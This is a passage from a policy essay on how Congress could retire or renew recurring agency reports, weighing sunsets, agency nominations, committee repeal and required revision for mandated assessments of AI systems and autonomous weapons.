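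The Eliminate Useless Reports Act, carried in S. 2073 and H.R. 5301, was meant to fix some of this. The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2024 that both chambers had passed the text in different packages, but it was not yet law. The act would have each agency put its nominations, with reasons, in its own budget papers, where the committees that oversee the agency are more likely to see them. But its public list of recurring reports covers those an agency has "submitted", which could leave out reports the agency is failing to write, and Congress should hear about those in particular.

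A committee can also repeal reports directly. Section 616 of the intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would do this. The committee that receives the reports is well placed to judge them, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section in one sentence and names none of the reports. A 1970 Senate study warned that people who care about one report may not notice when Congress repeals it along with others.

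### When authors judge their own reports

An agency that nominates its own report for elimination has a stake in the decision. It knows best what the report costs to produce, but it also knows which reports embarrass it and can easily see those as a waste of staff time. The Pentagon wanted to phase out the Selected Acquisition Reports, which had exposed overruns in its own programmes. It may have had good reasons, but Congress could not safely accept them without checking.

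An office can also be biased toward keeping its reports. The Section 809 Panel recommended ending two reports by the office that oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, because a larger report covered the same material. The office objected that the overlap was slight and that its own reports had a "broader focus". That may have been true, but an office whose work depends on a report is unlikely to call it redundant.

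Better evidence would help Congress overcome both biases. A 1993 study by the Clinton administration found that, in a 1986 effort to end reports, Congress eliminated 71 percent of those that agencies gave adequate reasons for ending and only 10 percent of the others. In 2003, Congress rejected most of the Pentagon's 183 proposed changes because the department couldn't show that the reports cost more than they were worth.

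For AI reports, the agency should supply the cost of each report, but someone else should recommend whether to keep it. If the Pentagon's AI office had to report each year on failures in its own systems, it could call the report duplicative because a classified briefing covers the same failures, and it would be technically right. The GAO could check whether the briefing reached the same people. Other users of the reports should also have a say. In the first round under the 2010 law, a White House environmental council took several reports off the agencies' lists of reports to eliminate because it still needed them.

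### A one- or two-year sunset for AI

The argument for a short sunset is stronger for AI than for most subjects, because the definitions and tests in an AI law can quickly go out of date. If the duty expired every year or two, Congress would have to reopen the text to renew it, but a busy committee could change only the date.

With a short sunset, Congress would also often have to decide whether to renew an assessment it had barely used. Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires a yearly assessment, with the first due a year later. Under a one-year sunset, the duty would end on the day the first report was due. Under a two-year sunset, Congress would have 12 months to read the first report and pass a renewal, or only six if the report came six months late, as many mandated reports have.

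Two yearly reports, even if delivered on time, would allow only one year-to-year comparison, while five would allow four. A single comparison can easily mislead when test results are noisy. An agency would also struggle to hire good testers for work that might end the following year.

The duty might also lapse by accident. Congress passes the defence act every year and can renew the duties in it then, but a duty in a separate AI law might have to wait for another bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' current list of reports has a separate part for those with sunset provisions. That should help prevent accidental lapses, though not for reports that go only to particular committees, such as the ones on autonomous weapons.

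A gap in AI assessments would do more damage than a gap in oil-spill research. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone would grow to about 13 times its starting level during a 30-month gap. Assessors might then have to start again with new tests, without anyone who remembered the old ones.

Congress has already put end dates on several of the Pentagon's AI duties. The AI Futures Steering Committee closes at the end of 2027. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a task force on isolated test environments for AI ends on 1 January 2030. Both have a limited job, so an end date makes sense. An end date makes less sense for the yearly reports on autonomous weapons, which run only through 2029. The Pentagon will probably still have such weapons in 2030, and Congress will still need to know which ones the Pentagon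 has approved.

### Revising the duty instead

Congress could instead keep the duty and require regular changes to its contents. California has taken a step towards this by requiring yearly advice on its definition of a frontier model. The main difference from an expiry date is that the duty would continue if legislators did nothing.

| Method | If Congress does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
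| Sunset | The duty ends | A useful report disappears |
| Agency nomination | The duty continues | Agencies target reports that embarrass them |
| Repeal by a committee | The duty continues | Outsiders don't notice the repeal |
| Required revision | The duty continues, possibly with old contents | The report goes stale |

An outdated assessment of frontier AI seems less dangerous than a missing one. Legislators can see that a test has become too easy and ask for a better one, and the agency will still have the staff to design it. But an assessment can stay outdated for years, as the Federal Reserve's money-supply ranges did.

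Congress could reduce that risk by letting the assessors make some changes without a new law. They could add questions and tests at any time but would need the committees' consent to drop one, so they couldn't quietly remove a question with an unwelcome answer. When they replaced a test, they would run both the old and new ones for one edition. Every two years they would propose new legal definitions, and the GAO would comment on them. If Congress didn't act, the old definitions would stay and the assessment would continue.

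Congress could add a longer sunset to this. Five years would give it several reports to judge by, and a warning a year before expiry would leave time for a renewal bill. The committees would also need to know who had used the reports and for what. Neither the 1995 Act nor the 2010 nomination process required anyone to keep that record, so an AI law should require it from the first edition.
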